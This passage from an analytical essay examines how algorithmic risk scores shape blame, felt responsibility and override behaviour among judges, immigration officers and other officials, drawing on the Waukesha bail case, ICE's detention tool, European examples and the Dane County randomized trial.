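If officials give a recommendation too much weight, the designer can issue it less often. McLaughlin and Spiess show that, under certain conditions, when officials face a small penalty for ignoring advice to detain, an algorithm should recommend detention in fewer cases as that penalty grows. The best advice to give an official can therefore differ from the decision the algorithm would make alone.

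Another option is to have the algorithm output "don't know" when its prediction is uncertain. The official then learns that the risk is middling and can decide either way without going against a recommendation.

Many officials receive a score instead of explicit advice, but they may treat a high score as a recommendation anyway. Albright quotes a school therapist who found it hard to imagine letting someone go after a tool had rated them high risk. For these cases, McLaughlin and Spiess propose withholding scores in the middle of the range. A tool might show scores below 45 percent and above 55 percent but leave the screen blank in between. A judge who sees a blank screen can't tell a 46 from a 54, but can act on a convincing answer in the courtroom without worrying about overruling a 54. In their example, this freedom is worth more than the lost information as long as the withheld range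 is narrow.

Withholding works in the model because the judge correctly reads a blank screen as a sign of middling risk. A real judge might take it as a warning or assume that the system had broken down. The judge also needs useful information that the algorithm lacks. A judge may have it in a courtroom where the defendant answers questions, but is less likely to have it on a Kentucky bail call. Albright found that judges treated defendants with scores from 6 to 13 much alike, probably because they couldn't tell a low "moderate" from a high one. Withholding more information from those judges would probably leave them guessing.

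Kentucky's own law took nearly the opposite approach. It recommended release for all moderate-risk defendants, where a cautious designer might have made no recommendation, and made none for high-risk defendants. Decisions about high-risk defendants then barely changed, which is some evidence that officials carry on as before when a law makes no recommendation. But a legislature that wants to change decisions has little reason to leave out borderline cases, because those are the decisions a recommendation can change most easily.

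A large experiment reported in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* supports giving advice selectively. People made better decisions with an algorithm that advised them only when advice was likely to help than with one that followed a fixed approach. However, the selective algorithm chose when to advise based on whether advice would improve the decision, without accounting for whether a person would be afraid to reject it. To find out whether withholding advice frees officials from the fear of blame, researchers would have to test it on people who can get into trouble for being wrong.

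## Who is blamed, and who feels responsible, when a score was involved

An official whose decision ends badly may face public criticism, be questioned by a superior, and privately feel that they caused the harm. People often call all of this "responsibility", but each can occur without the others. A caseworker who is never named in the newspapers may still lose a promotion, and a judge whom nobody criticizes may still feel guilty about a sentence.

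A risk score could affect each of these differently. A recommendation might protect a judge from bad press but not satisfy the chief judge, or it might leave the judge just as exposed to blame while making the decision feel less like their own. Felt responsibility, the sense that a decision is one's own, can matter even when nobody else will ever learn of a mistake, as is usual when someone stays in jail needlessly.

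### Blame avoidance

In 1986, the political scientist R. Kent Weaver argued that politicians are usually more anxious to avoid blame than to claim credit, because voters react more strongly to losses than to equal gains. Politicians may therefore give up power they would otherwise want to keep. For example, if a law raises pensions automatically with prices, no legislator has to cast an unpopular vote on them each year. Christopher Hood applied the idea more widely to public officials in *The Blame Game* (2011). One strategy he describes is to follow a fixed protocol instead of using judgment, so that the official can point to the protocol if something goes wrong.

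A judge who fears blame might detain a defendant because the score is high, or might cite the score only to support a decision already made, as the judge in the Loomis case said he had. *Algorithms and Autonomy* (2021) uses the term "agency laundering" to mean, roughly, using an automated system to obscure one's own responsibility, and applies it to risk assessment in sentencing. The charge seems fair when a judge hides behind a score, but less so when the judge openly cites it as one reason among several.

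### Answering for the outcome or for the process

Officials' behavior under scrutiny depends partly on what they have to answer for. A superior who applies outcome accountability asks whether the released defendant committed a crime, while one who applies process accountability asks how the judge reached the decision, regardless of what happened afterwards.

In a 1999 research review, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock found that accountability makes people think more carefully only under certain conditions. It helps most when people know, before they form an opinion, that they will have to explain their reasoning to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. If they know what the audience wants to hear, they tend to shift their views toward it. If they have already committed themselves, they tend to defend what they did, and having to answer for the outcome can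 make this worse.

Suppose a defendant has a high score because the database lists another man's arrests under his name. The judge notices the error and releases him, and he commits a robbery. The decision was good if the judge is held accountable for the process, since the reason for rejecting the score was sound, but bad if the judge is held accountable for the outcome. A judge who expects to be held accountable for outcomes may therefore be tempted to follow a score they know is wrong.

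Process accountability can also fail if the superior asks only whether the official followed the tool. The official then knows what the superior wants and is likely to conform rather than think harder. An agency runs this risk if its supervisors review only decisions that override the tool.

### Surden's argument

Surden (2019), in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Law*, describes how a score could put pressure on a judge. If a judge releases a defendant despite a high risk score and the defendant commits a crime, the record contains a seemingly precise number that the judge chose to disregard, and critics will want to know why. Surden concludes that following the recommendation is the "safer route" for the judge, who can always point to the score as a justification.

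Part of this argument would hold without any score, because people rarely find out that a detention was needless. The score adds to the pressure only if other people blame a judge more for a failed release when the judge ignored the score, or less when the judge followed it. Researchers can test whether people assign blame in these ways.

### The Waukesha parade

The Milwaukee bail case that Albright cites seems at first to support Surden. On November 21, 2021, Darrell Brooks drove an SUV through a Christmas parade in Waukesha, Wisconsin, killing six people and injuring more than 60. Ten days earlier he had paid $1,000 bail in neighboring Milwaukee County, where prosecutors had charged him after he allegedly ran over the mother of his child. He was already awaiting trial there in a gun case. The day after the parade, the Milwaukee County District Attorney's Office (2021) called its own bail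 request "inappropriately low" and inconsistent with Brooks's risk assessment.

On that assessment, the Public Safety Assessment, Brooks scored 4 out of 6 for failure to appear and 6 out of 6 for new criminal activity, and had enough points to trigger the violence flag, according to TMJ4's *Waukesha suspect's assessment peppered with red flags*. CBS 58's *'This is your deepest fear'* reported that a defendant in the highest risk category would normally face high cash bail. WPR reported that fourteen Republican legislators asked the governor to remove the district attorney, John Chisholm, for neglecting his duty.

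But the prosecutor who requested the bail had never seen the score, so she had not overridden it. WUWM's *Milwaukee DA blames human error for low bail in previous case* (2021) reports that Chisholm told county supervisors nobody had uploaded the assessment to the case management system. The assistant prosecutor was in the middle of a jury trial and had nearly two dozen felony cases to review. She saw that the bail in Brooks's earlier case was $500 and doubled it, which looks very much like anchoring. The court had reduced that earlier bail from $7,500 because it couldn't give him the speedy trial he had demanded, so the amount was a poor indication of how dangerous he was.

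The score still affected the blame, because it let critics argue that officials should have seen the danger coming. The score is weak evidence for that claim. In the developers' data, nearly nine in ten people with the highest violence score had no new violent criminal activity on record before trial. A high score in the file can make a disaster look more predictable than it was. But a $1,000 bail would surely have caused outrage without any score, given the six deaths and what Brooks had allegedly done with his car less than three weeks earlier. Nobody can tell from this case how much the score added to the blame.

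The Brooks case counts against Albright's assumption that a judge who requires money bail escapes blame if the defendant pays and then commits a crime. Brooks paid his bail, and people blamed officials for not setting it higher.

Public criticism and action by superiors also fell on different people. Chisholm, an elected official, took much of the public criticism, although his assistant had chosen the amount. WisPolitics' *Evers attorney finds complaint insufficient to start process* (2022) reported that in January 2022 an attorney working for the governor found that a complaint from local residents was not enough to start removing him. Cedric Cornwall, the commissioner who had approved the bail, had been filling in for a colleague on vacation. The court moved him to non-criminal cases indefinitely. TMJ4's *Court Commissioner who set low bail for Waukesha Parade suspect reassigned indefinitely*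 reported that the chief judge did not comment on whether the move was discipline, and that the assistant prosecutor was still in the same job.

### How the public assigns blame

In *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy tested a scenario much like Surden's on three samples of Americans. They preregistered the experiments, putting their predictions on record before looking at the data. In the scenario, a judge grants probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then kills a pedestrian in another drunk-driving accident.

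The researchers randomly varied the advice the judge received, using seven versions. In one, the judge decided alone. In the other six, an algorithm, a probation officer or both recommended either probation, and the judge agreed, or prison, and the judge disagreed. Participants then rated how much they blamed the judge, from 1 to 10.

Ozer and colleagues predicted that people would blame a judge less for following the algorithm and more for ignoring it. Their first experiment, which combined samples of 923 and 1,842 people, did not show this pattern. Compared with a judge who decided alone, a judge was blamed more both for following the algorithm (by about 9 percent of the scale) and for ignoring it (by about 6 percent). The difference between following and ignoring could easily be due to chance, and advice from a probation officer had much the same effect as advice from the algorithm.

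These effects were small (Cohen's d between 0.16 and 0.28), and the researchers found no effect on whether people would vote for the judge. Participants blamed the algorithm when it had recommended probation, but they didn't blame the judge any less as a result. This counts against the idea that a judge can share blame with whoever wrote the advice.

The second experiment repeated three of the versions with 1,423 new participants. The judge who followed the algorithm and the judge who ignored it again received slightly more blame than the judge who decided alone, but this time the differences were not statistically significant. The algorithm's advice probably made little difference to how much people blamed the judge.

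Blame varied with how much participants trusted experts. When the judge ignored the algorithm, the participants who trusted experts most assigned about 33 percent more blame than those who trusted them least. Only the participants with the highest trust, who were a minority, blamed the judge more for ignoring the algorithm than for deciding alone. A judge in a county where people trust experts might therefore have more reason to fear blame for overriding a score than a judge elsewhere.

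Ozer and colleagues also asked whether people saw following the algorithm as a failure to do the job. Participants who read that the judge had followed it were more likely to say that the judge should have relied more on their own judgment, and people who said so assigned more blame. The researchers attribute about 66 percent of the extra blame for following the algorithm to this belief. That percentage deserves little weight, because the extra blame in this sample was indistinguishable from zero and the researchers warn that this part of the analysis is not very robust. The explanation is still plausible, and it fits one participant's comment about judges that "they hold the office".

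The experiments only partly test Surden's argument, because in every version the judge released the driver and a pedestrian died. They show that advice barely changed the blame for a failed release, but not that a judge is as safe from blame when releasing someone as when detaining them. If the judge had sent the driver to prison, there would have been no death to explain. Judges are therefore still pulled toward detention because mistaken releases are visible, even if a high score adds little to that pull.

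Blame may also depend on the kind of wrongdoing. MIT IDE's *The Algorithm Let Them Do It; The Algorithm Helped Them Do It* (2022) describes research in which people held a racially biased decision-maker less responsible when an AI system had contributed to the decision. A human adviser reduced perceived responsibility about as much. Perhaps people can attribute a bias to the adviser but expect a judge to answer personally for letting a dangerous driver go.

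### Blame that officials expect

Judges may act to avoid blame that the public would not assign. They have to decide before anyone reacts, so their decisions depend on the reaction they expect, and they rarely find out whether they are right because most releases never make the news. Their idea of public anger probably comes from notorious cases such as the Waukesha parade attack, and from what colleagues say about those cases.

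A judge may also have good reason to worry about reactions that a survey can't measure. Participants read a short description of an imaginary judge and gave a rating, but a real judge may face months of news coverage. An election opponent who puts the risk score in an advertisement needs to persuade only some of the voters. The judge may worry less about the average voter than about a chief judge who can assign them to small claims court.

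This makes it easier to reconcile the survey with what happened in Kentucky, where judges became more lenient after the state recommended release. Ozer and colleagues conclude that algorithms will not provide a shortcut to reducing mass incarceration, partly because they don't shield officials from criticism. That conclusion is too strong, because believing that a recommendation will offer protection can change a judge's decisions even if the belief is false.

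To help settle the matter, researchers could show judges the drunk-driver scenario, ask how much blame they think the public would assign in each version, and compare their answers with the public's actual ratings. If judges expect following the algorithm to protect them from blame, they are overestimating the protection, and telling them the survey's results might change how much they rely on scores.

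### Whether officials feel less responsible

Apart from any fear of blame, it matters who seems responsible for a decision, because an official who feels that the system made it may put less effort into checking whether it is right.

*It's not my responsibility* (Jolly, Dunlop and colleagues, 2025) reports two simulations of office work that compared people whose algorithm left them room to decide with people whose algorithm restricted them. In the first, with 276 participants, people with the restrictive algorithm behaved unethically more often, disadvantaging customers to benefit the organization. In the second, with 256 participants, those with the restrictive algorithm felt less personal responsibility for the harm their decisions caused. They assigned it instead to an authority, which could be a person or the technology itself.

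The setting was commercial, but the same worry applies to government. A benefits clerk who feels that the system has already decided might find it easier to refuse an applicant who seems deserving.

Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, tested how much an AI system must restrict people's choices before they feel less responsible for the outcome. They had 274 people watch videos from a delivery drone and respond to ten emergencies, such as bad weather. Each time, participants saw six possible actions and had seven seconds to choose one. A simulated AI system left all six available for some participants and grayed out all but four, two or one for others. In the last emergency, the drone crashed whatever they chose. The researchers then asked how strongly participants agreed that they were responsible for the crash.

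People with only one available action felt less responsible than people with two, four or six. The researchers found no significant differences among the groups that had more than one.

People who had a choice of actions felt more responsible for the final crash than people who had none, even though nobody could have prevented it. They seem to have felt responsible because they had made a choice.

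A judge who receives a risk score can still detain or release the defendant, so the judge is more like the participants who had several choices. On this evidence, a score alone should not make judges feel much less responsible. The comparison is loose because the system in the experiment removed options without recommending any of those that remained. The participants were also not experts, and no real drone crashed.

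Participants with only one available action could reject it and do nothing, but they did so in only 22 of 700 decisions, probably because doing nothing would not have saved the drone. Officials with the right to override a score may also feel that they have no real alternative, for instance because no treatment place or supervised release program is available. They might then feel as little responsibility as the participants with one option.

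It is less clear whether people can share responsibility with a machine as they would with a colleague. *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine* (Kirchkamp and Strobel, 2018) used a version of the dictator game, in which people decide how much money to give someone who has no say. Participants made the decision jointly with either another person or a machine, and felt about equally responsible and guilty in both cases.

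Other research does find a difference between human and algorithmic advisers. The 806 participants in *Choosing between human and algorithmic advisors* (2023) saw human advisers as more responsible than algorithmic ones, and this affected which kind they preferred. Three experiments with more than 400 managers, reported in *Me and the Other. Why we can't blame the algorithm?* from Poznań University of Economics and Business, suggest that people can't share responsibility with an algorithm as they can with a colleague. This might make them more careful, since they know that the decision is theirs alone.

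If so, a judge might feel more alone with a risk score than with a probation officer's recommendation. That would be a point in favor of scores, but the findings are too mixed to rely on, and none of these studies observed judges at work.

### The moral crumple zone

Surden worries that officials will use a score to escape blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes the opposite danger, that people will blame an official for a system the official barely controls. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can likewise absorb the blame for its failures, which protects the system and the organization behind it.

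One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open, but an indicator light in the control room led the operators to believe it had closed. Many people still blamed the accident on operator error.

Something similar could happen to a bail judge. Suppose a clerk types the wrong date of birth, the tool produces a low score, and the judge has a few minutes and no way to check the records. If the judge releases the defendant, who then kills someone, the county can say that the score was only advice and that the judge made the decision. This is true, but it draws attention away from the clerk, the developer and the officials who chose the tool and allowed so little time per case.

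These grounds do not excuse every official. A judge who has a full file, an hour to read it and a defendant to question has a good deal of control, and deserves criticism for accepting an absurd score. The Waukesha case is harder to classify. Chisholm called the low bail "human error", but by his own account his assistant was overloaded and had no access to the assessment, and his office had lost six prosecutor positions since 2018. Still, the assistant could read the charges, and the tool had not failed.

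The survey by Ozer and colleagues gives Elish's argument some support, because people who blamed the algorithm did not blame the judge less. But the judge in their scenario was free to reject the advice, so participants may have thought that judges should answer for their own decisions. A better test would vary how much time and information the judge had. If people blamed a judge with three minutes and no file as much as one with a full hearing, that would be much stronger evidence of a moral crumple zone.

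Officials may also blame themselves unfairly, as people in the drone experiment did when they felt responsible for a crash they could not have prevented. Faas and colleagues warn that designers may be tempted to offer "pseudo-choices", which leave a person nominally in charge with no real ability to prevent harm. A judge who may override any score but has no time to check one is in a similar position.

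## How override rules and supervisors turn a score into the default

An agency can get its staff to follow a tool without ordering them to, by letting them accept a score with a single click and requiring extra work to override it. Most officials will then accept the score unless they feel strongly about a case, so their right to override it has little effect.

### The price of disagreeing

Agencies commonly require officials to give reasons for departing from a recommendation but not for following it. Writing these reasons takes time, and because they go on file under the official's name, an investigator can criticize them if the case ends badly. An official who followed the recommendation has no written reasons to criticize. Readers of the file can also see why an official rejected a recommendation, but they can't tell whether an official who accepted one thought about the case at all.

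In Kentucky, the reason for an override could be two words long. Disagreeing with the tool takes much more work where a supervisor has to approve it, as in some child protection agencies. In a hypothetical case, an officer needs 12 minutes to write up a release that the tool advises against, and supervisors approve half of these requests. The officer then spends an average of 24 minutes for each approved release. If supervisors start approving only one request in four, the average rises to 48 minutes. An officer might reasonably stop asking, and the supervisors, seeing few requests, might conclude that officers agree with the tool.

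Many agencies also count overrides. An official with an unusually high count may have to defend the total as well as each override, and a good reason for one override doesn't justify the total. When officials are short of time, an override also leaves less time for the next person's case. An officer who has 16 minutes per case and spends 12 of them on the paperwork for an override has to hurry through someone else's file.

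If a tool predicts better than officials do, and many of their overrides rest on hunches, requiring a reason for each override should discourage the weakest ones. But it also discourages sound overrides, especially when the official's reason is hard to explain in a text box. An agency could instead ask for a sentence of explanation whatever the official decides. That would take more time overall, but agreeing with the tool would no longer be easier than overriding it.

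### The immigration detention tool

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) decides within about 48 hours of an arrest whether to hold someone during their deportation case. Since January 2013, its officers nationwide have run a program called the Risk Classification Assessment on nearly every adult they take into custody. ICE kept the scoring secret, but Evans and Koulish (2020), in *Manipulating Risk*, reconstructed it from documents they obtained by suing the government.

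The officer first records any "special vulnerability", such as pregnancy or a serious illness, and the software checks whether the law makes detention mandatory. It then adds up points for danger to the public, mostly from criminal records, and for flight risk, which originally depended a good deal on family ties and a stable address. The software converts each total to low, medium or high, and the two levels together determine one of four outputs: release, detention with the chance of release on bond, detention without bond, or "supervisor to determine", which contains no recommendation.

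The officer then agrees with the recommendation or gives reasons for disagreeing. A supervisor makes the final decision in every case and must also explain any departure from the recommendation. Supervisors see the levels but don't have to open the individual facts behind them.

ICE changed the points and bands repeatedly. For example, in 2013 a person with a low flight risk and two traffic offenses in the past five years, worth 2 points each, scored 4. That meant a low danger to the public, and the tool recommended release. In January 2014 ICE lowered the top of the low band from 4 to 3, so the same person was rated a medium danger and the tool left the decision to a supervisor. In February 2015 ICE stopped counting most traffic offenses, and the person was rated a low danger again.

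The flight-risk score changed more drastically. In 2014, living with close family, having spent six months at one address, and having a citizen spouse or child each took 3 points off. From February 2015, entering the country without authorization after January 1, 2014 added 14 points, and most community ties no longer counted. Even if all three deductions had still applied, someone who entered this way would have scored 5, and in 2014 a score of 3 had been enough for "high".

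The 14 points came from President Obama's enforcement policy of November 2014, which made recent arrivals a priority for deportation. Evans and Koulish conclude that political preferences drove the algorithm, and the evidence for this is hard to rebut. A recent arrival may be more likely to abscond than a long-settled resident, but it is hard to believe that anyone used data on who absconds to calculate a weight that outweighs everything else. Evans and Koulish asked the government for the evidence behind its choice of factors and received none. Not every edit was harsh, as the traffic offenses show.

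### Two outputs disappear

The tool stopped recommending bond in February 2015, under President Obama, and release in June 2017, under President Trump. According to Defense One (2018), the Department of Homeland Security said it had removed "release" to align the process with Trump's executive order on border security. Officers could still propose release or bond, and supervisors could order either where the law allowed it.

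Hausman (2020), in *Declaration of David Hausman*, a statement for a lawsuit against ICE, counted the final decisions of its New York City office. The figures include people whom the law required ICE to detain:

| Year | Cases | Detained without bond | Bond set | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 3,920 | 60% | 559 | 1,025 |
| 2015 | 1,926 | 92% | 45 | 116 |
| 2016 | 1,524 | 94% | 1 | 84 |
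| 2017 | 2,969 | 97% | 4 | 71 |
| 2018 | 3,288 | 99% | 1 | 45 |

Officials in New York could still set bond after the tool stopped suggesting it, but they almost never did. In all of 2016, they set bond for only one person. They may have read the missing suggestion as an instruction not to set bond, or few of them may have thought it worth the paperwork when an immigration judge could set one later.

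The table also shows that most of the fall in releases happened in 2015, when the tool could still recommend release but had become much less likely to do so. The declaration compares the whole period before June 5, 2017, when officials released about 16 percent of people, with the period afterwards, when they released under 2 percent. That comparison makes the 2017 change appear to have caused a drop that had mostly happened two years earlier.

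Until June 2017, the tool usually recommended release for people it rated low for both danger and flight risk. It made 148 of these recommendations in New York in 2017, all by June 5. Officials released only 33 people with this rating in the whole year and set a bond for 3, so they must have rejected at least 112 of the 148 recommendations.

After the change, the tool didn't recommend detention for most low-risk people either. In 2018 it made no recommendation in 144 of 163 cases and left the decision to a supervisor. Officials released 5 people and detained 158. In Hausman's tables, roughly 97 percent is the share of low-risk people whom officials detained. The Intercept reported 97 percent as the share for whom the algorithm had recommended detention after June 2017.

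### What changed on June 5, 2017

The best estimate of the effect comes from *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman 2025), which compares decisions made just before and just after a software update on June 5, 2017. Officials' attitudes and the mix of people under arrest were changing throughout that year, but neither is likely to have changed suddenly on that day.

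The share of decisions in which ICE released someone, including on bond, fell from around 10 percent to around 5 percent.

If officers had kept to their own view of each case, they would have overridden the new detention recommendations often enough to keep the release rate at 10 percent. But their override rate rose only slightly, even though the tool now recommended detention in more than nine cases out of ten. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who ordered a release against the tool's recommendation, which worked against even this small rise. Officers who favored release had often had the tool's support before the change, but now they had to give reasons and persuade a more skeptical supervisor.

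At the same time, ICE also altered the flight-risk scores and cut by two-thirds the number of cases the tool referred to supervisors. Hausman says the data can't show how much of the effect came from the changed scores rather than the lost recommendation. Some officers may have detained more people because they saw "high" where they would previously have seen "medium".

The effort of writing reasons can't be the whole explanation. Officers had to explain a departure in either direction, yet they overrode the tool's release recommendations well over half the time while the tool still made them, and its detention recommendations almost never. They were evidently willing to write reasons when they wanted to detain someone. Hausman suggests that the pattern may reflect officers' lack of independence, since they answer to supervisors, unlike judges. Officers' own preferences and their fear of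 a visible error would also favor detention. The override rule seems to have restrained mainly the officers who wanted to be lenient.

### When officials change the tool

Overrides can also lead an agency to change the tool. According to *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump* (Koulish and Evans, 2020), ICE has said that it judges its tool partly by how often staff override the recommendations. By that standard, a tool improves whenever its recommendations move closer to what officials already do, even if its predictions are no more accurate. The edits of January 2014 were meant to reduce overrides, according to an internal message, by recommending detention for more people with criminal records and release for more people with community ties and no record.

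In New York, officials overrode the tool in about 15 percent of cases with a low danger rating in February 2017 and in almost 40 percent in May. The rate dropped in June, when the tool stopped recommending release. Koulish and Evans argue that the officials had in effect trained the algorithm. But the department attributed the change in the tool to the executive order, which is enough to explain it, so the overrides may have had little to do with it. Either way, the tool had stopped giving the advice officials objected to, so the fall in the override rate doesn't mean that they had grown more deferential.

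Officials' willingness to disagree with a tool also changes while the tool stays the same. In *The Human Factor*, Koulish and Calvo (2019) studied 1.4 million ICE assessments from 2012 to 2016. Under one version of the tool, officers' rate of disagreement fell from 30 percent to a little over 15 percent in the year after the 2012 election. Under a later version, it rose from about 4 percent to almost 14 percent as the 2016 election approached. Koulish and Calvo see a political influence in these changes, since the officers' union had endorsed Trump. The earlier fall could just as well have happened because officers got used to new software or gave up disagreeing with it.

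### Poland, Spain and Britain

From 2014, Polish job centers used a program that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the kinds of help they could get. The government presented the program as an aid to clerks, who could change the profile. According to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, they did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases. The foundation attributed this to lack of time, fear of trouble with supervisors and a belief that the computer was objective. Poland abandoned the system in 2019, after its Constitutional Tribunal ruled against part of the legal basis.

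Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman's partner or former partner will attack her again. An officer fills in a questionnaire, and the resulting risk level determines how much protection the woman gets. The officer may raise the level but not lower it. A 2022 audit by the Eticas Foundation reported that officers kept the automatic level in 95 percent of cases. Officials told the *New York Times* in 2024 that they train officers to overrule the system when the evidence justifies it.

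The Spanish rule guards against one kind of mistake, leaving a woman in danger without protection. It also makes the 95 percent figure harder to interpret, because an officer who thinks a level is too high has no way to record this and is counted as agreeing.

The British Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases to recommend which cases its staff should act on. As at ICE, an official has to write an explanation to reject a recommendation but not to accept one, according to documents that the campaign group Privacy International obtained and the *Guardian* reported on in 2024. The Home Office replied that a person reviews every recommendation. No override rate seems to be public, so outsiders can't tell how much that review changes.

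### Agreement or deference

A low override rate does not prove that officials are rubber-stamping the scores. If a tool is good and most cases are easy, a careful official will agree with it nearly every time. The Polish clerks' 1 percent override rate would be unremarkable if the profiles were almost always right.

An agency could check whether officials agree with a tool or merely defer to it by having some of them decide a sample of cases without seeing its output. If they reach the tool's answer in 80 percent of cases, while colleagues who see the output match it in 99 percent, the output seems to be changing about 19 decisions in every 100. That isn't necessarily bad, because the tool may be right in those cases. The agency could also plant errors in test files, such as another person's conviction, and count how many officials notice. For a few months, it could require reasons for agreement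 as well as disagreement. If overrides then rose, the rule requiring reasons only for disagreement had been suppressing them.

The ICE update worked a little like an experiment of this kind, because the tool's advice changed overnight while the same kinds of people were being arrested. The halving of releases is therefore good evidence that officers didn't just happen to agree with the tool, but it doesn't show whether they trusted the new output or took it as an order.

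According to the lawsuit against ICE, its New York office had departed from the tool's recommendations in under 1 percent of cases since 2017, but immigration judges granted bond to about 40 percent of the people it detained, The Intercept reported. This suggests that many of the detentions were at least debatable. But judges hear from the detained person, sometimes with a lawyer, weeks after the officer decided, and they may disagree because they know more. The 1 percent figure also doesn't measure how harsh supervisors are, because detaining someone after the tool has declined to make a recommendation isn't an override.

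### The right to a human decision

Lawmakers usually respond to worries about these tools by requiring a person to oversee them. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, sorted 41 laws, guidelines and related documents by their approach to oversight. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and 7 require "meaningful" human involvement.

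A limit on fully automated decisions is easy to evade. The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, limits decisions "based solely on automated processing", so an agency could try to escape the limit by adding a clerk who approves everything. The EU's highest court made this harder in December 2023. It ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if the recipient relies heavily on the score.

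Article 14 of the EU's AI Act goes further by requiring developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. The Act's high-risk list includes many uses in policing, migration, public benefits and the courts, although a simple table of points may not meet its definition of AI. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (*National Law Review*, 2026).

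Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that an official be able to override a system, but it doesn't limit how much work an override can take. An agency could apparently comply while requiring a page of reasons and a supervisor's signature for every override, as long as the official had the authority and training to request one.

Green, who also ran the bail and loan experiments with Chen, thinks such laws do more harm than good. He begins with evidence that people are bad at judging a tool's advice. They follow wrong advice and reject right advice, explanations can make them trust a mistaken output more, and training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. Agencies often adopt a tool because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to catch the tool's errors.

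Green also argues that if oversight doesn't work, a law that requires it reassures the public without protecting anyone, and lets agencies use tools they would otherwise have to fix or abandon. Such a law also shifts blame onto frontline staff. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man based on a facial recognition match, the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time, blamed "sloppy" investigative work. Green holds the chief and the vendors more responsible than the detectives, because they chose to use the system.

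The evidence is more mixed than this summary suggests. Most of the experiments score people on how well they predict. By that measure, releasing a high-risk defendant to care for two children is an error if the defendant is later rearrested, even though it may have been the right decision. Green replies that people struggle to weigh such considerations once a score has drawn their attention to risk, and his own experiments offer some support for this. Some overrides also catch mistakes. In one evaluation that Green cites, child protection staff corrected many of a tool's errors.

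Green's criticism of the Loomis ruling is only partly fair. He says the court contradicted itself, because a score is useless if it may not change a sentence, and it can improve sentences only by changing some of them. But a score can reasonably tip the decision in a close case without settling other cases, and "inform but not determine" is a clumsy way of saying so. His criticism of the result is stronger, since the court upheld the sentence partly because the score had supposedly made no difference to it.

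Green would require agencies to justify a tool in writing before they use it, with evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and then win public approval. The ICE case supports much of this proposal. An officer and then a supervisor reviewed each case, and the supervisor could release anyone whom the law did not require ICE to detain. Their review did not prevent a change that halved releases. The change was in effect a decision by the agency's leadership about how many people to detain, and no reviewer of individual cases could have undone it.

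But approval before adoption would not have been enough at ICE. The agency used 19 versions of its tool between 2012 and 2016, and the public learned of the 2017 change from journalists. A review in 2012 would have examined a tool that could still recommend release. Reviewers would have seen later changes only if ICE had been required to seek approval again each time it changed the points, the bands or the list of possible outputs.

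## What judges do with risk scores in practice

Judges often override risk scores, and in the courts that researchers have studied most carefully, giving judges scores has changed the overall pattern of decisions fairly little. A judge usually doesn't have to persuade anyone to override a score, whereas an immigration officer has to persuade a supervisor. Judges also tend to have settled ways of handling cases before they see a score.

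### The Dane County trial

The most direct evidence comes from a randomized trial of the Public Safety Assessment in Dane County, Wisconsin. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports the trial's early results. A court employee numbered each case as it came in, and court staff gave the judge a printout with the scores, the criminal history behind them and a recommendation only if the number was even. In every case the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and the lawyers sometimes added facts about the defendant's job, family or record.

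The judge could accept a signature bond, which is a promise to return to court, or demand cash. The early results cover the first hearing of 1,891 people during the trial's first year, with a year of follow-up:

| | No score | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Signature bond | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| Cash bond up to $1,000 | 14.0% | 13.7% |
| Larger cash bond | 11.2% | 11.9% |
| Missed court | 29.3% | 29.7% |
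| New criminal activity | 28.0% | 27.3% |
| New violent criminal activity | 5.2% | 6.3% |

The two columns are nearly the same, and Imai and colleagues conclude that the scores had little effect on average. But the trial had too few cases to rule out a modest effect. The scores could plausibly have raised or lowered the share of signature bonds by as much as four percentage points.

Similar totals could also hide better decisions, if the judge released more harmless people and detained more dangerous ones. Imai and colleagues therefore divide defendants into three groups. "Safe" defendants would do no harm whatever the judge decided, "preventable" ones would do harm only if released, and "risky" ones would do harm either way. Nobody can tell which group a particular defendant belongs to. But if the score affects defendants only through the judge's decision, and detention never causes a failure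 that release would have avoided, then

change in detention of preventable cases = (failure rate without score − failure rate with score) ÷ share of preventable cases

New criminal activity fell by 0.7 percentage points when the judge saw a score. If detention could have prevented a new crime in 20 percent of cases (an invented figure), the judge would have detained only three or four more of every 100 people in that group (0.7 / 20 = 3.5 percent). For missed court dates, the same formula gives a small change in the wrong direction. Chance could easily explain both results.

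Ben-Michael and colleagues published a later analysis of the trial in 2025. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, it found that 70 percent of decisions followed the recommendations, with no significant change in either needless detentions or releases of people who reoffended.

Much of the 70 percent adherence could be coincidence. The judge chose a signature bond in about three quarters of cases even without a score. If the tool also recommended a signature bond in three quarters of cases, and the judge never looked at its recommendations, the two would still agree 62.5 percent of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25), assuming their choices were unrelated.

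The judge may also have had good reason to disagree with the recommendations. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that following the recommendations alone would have led to more errors than the judge made without them, including requiring cash bail from more people who would not have reoffended.

### Seeing scores in half the cases

A single judge took part in the trial and saw scores in about half the cases. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) argues that this could distort the result, because comparing cases with and without scores assumes that a score in one case has no effect on the judge's decision in another.

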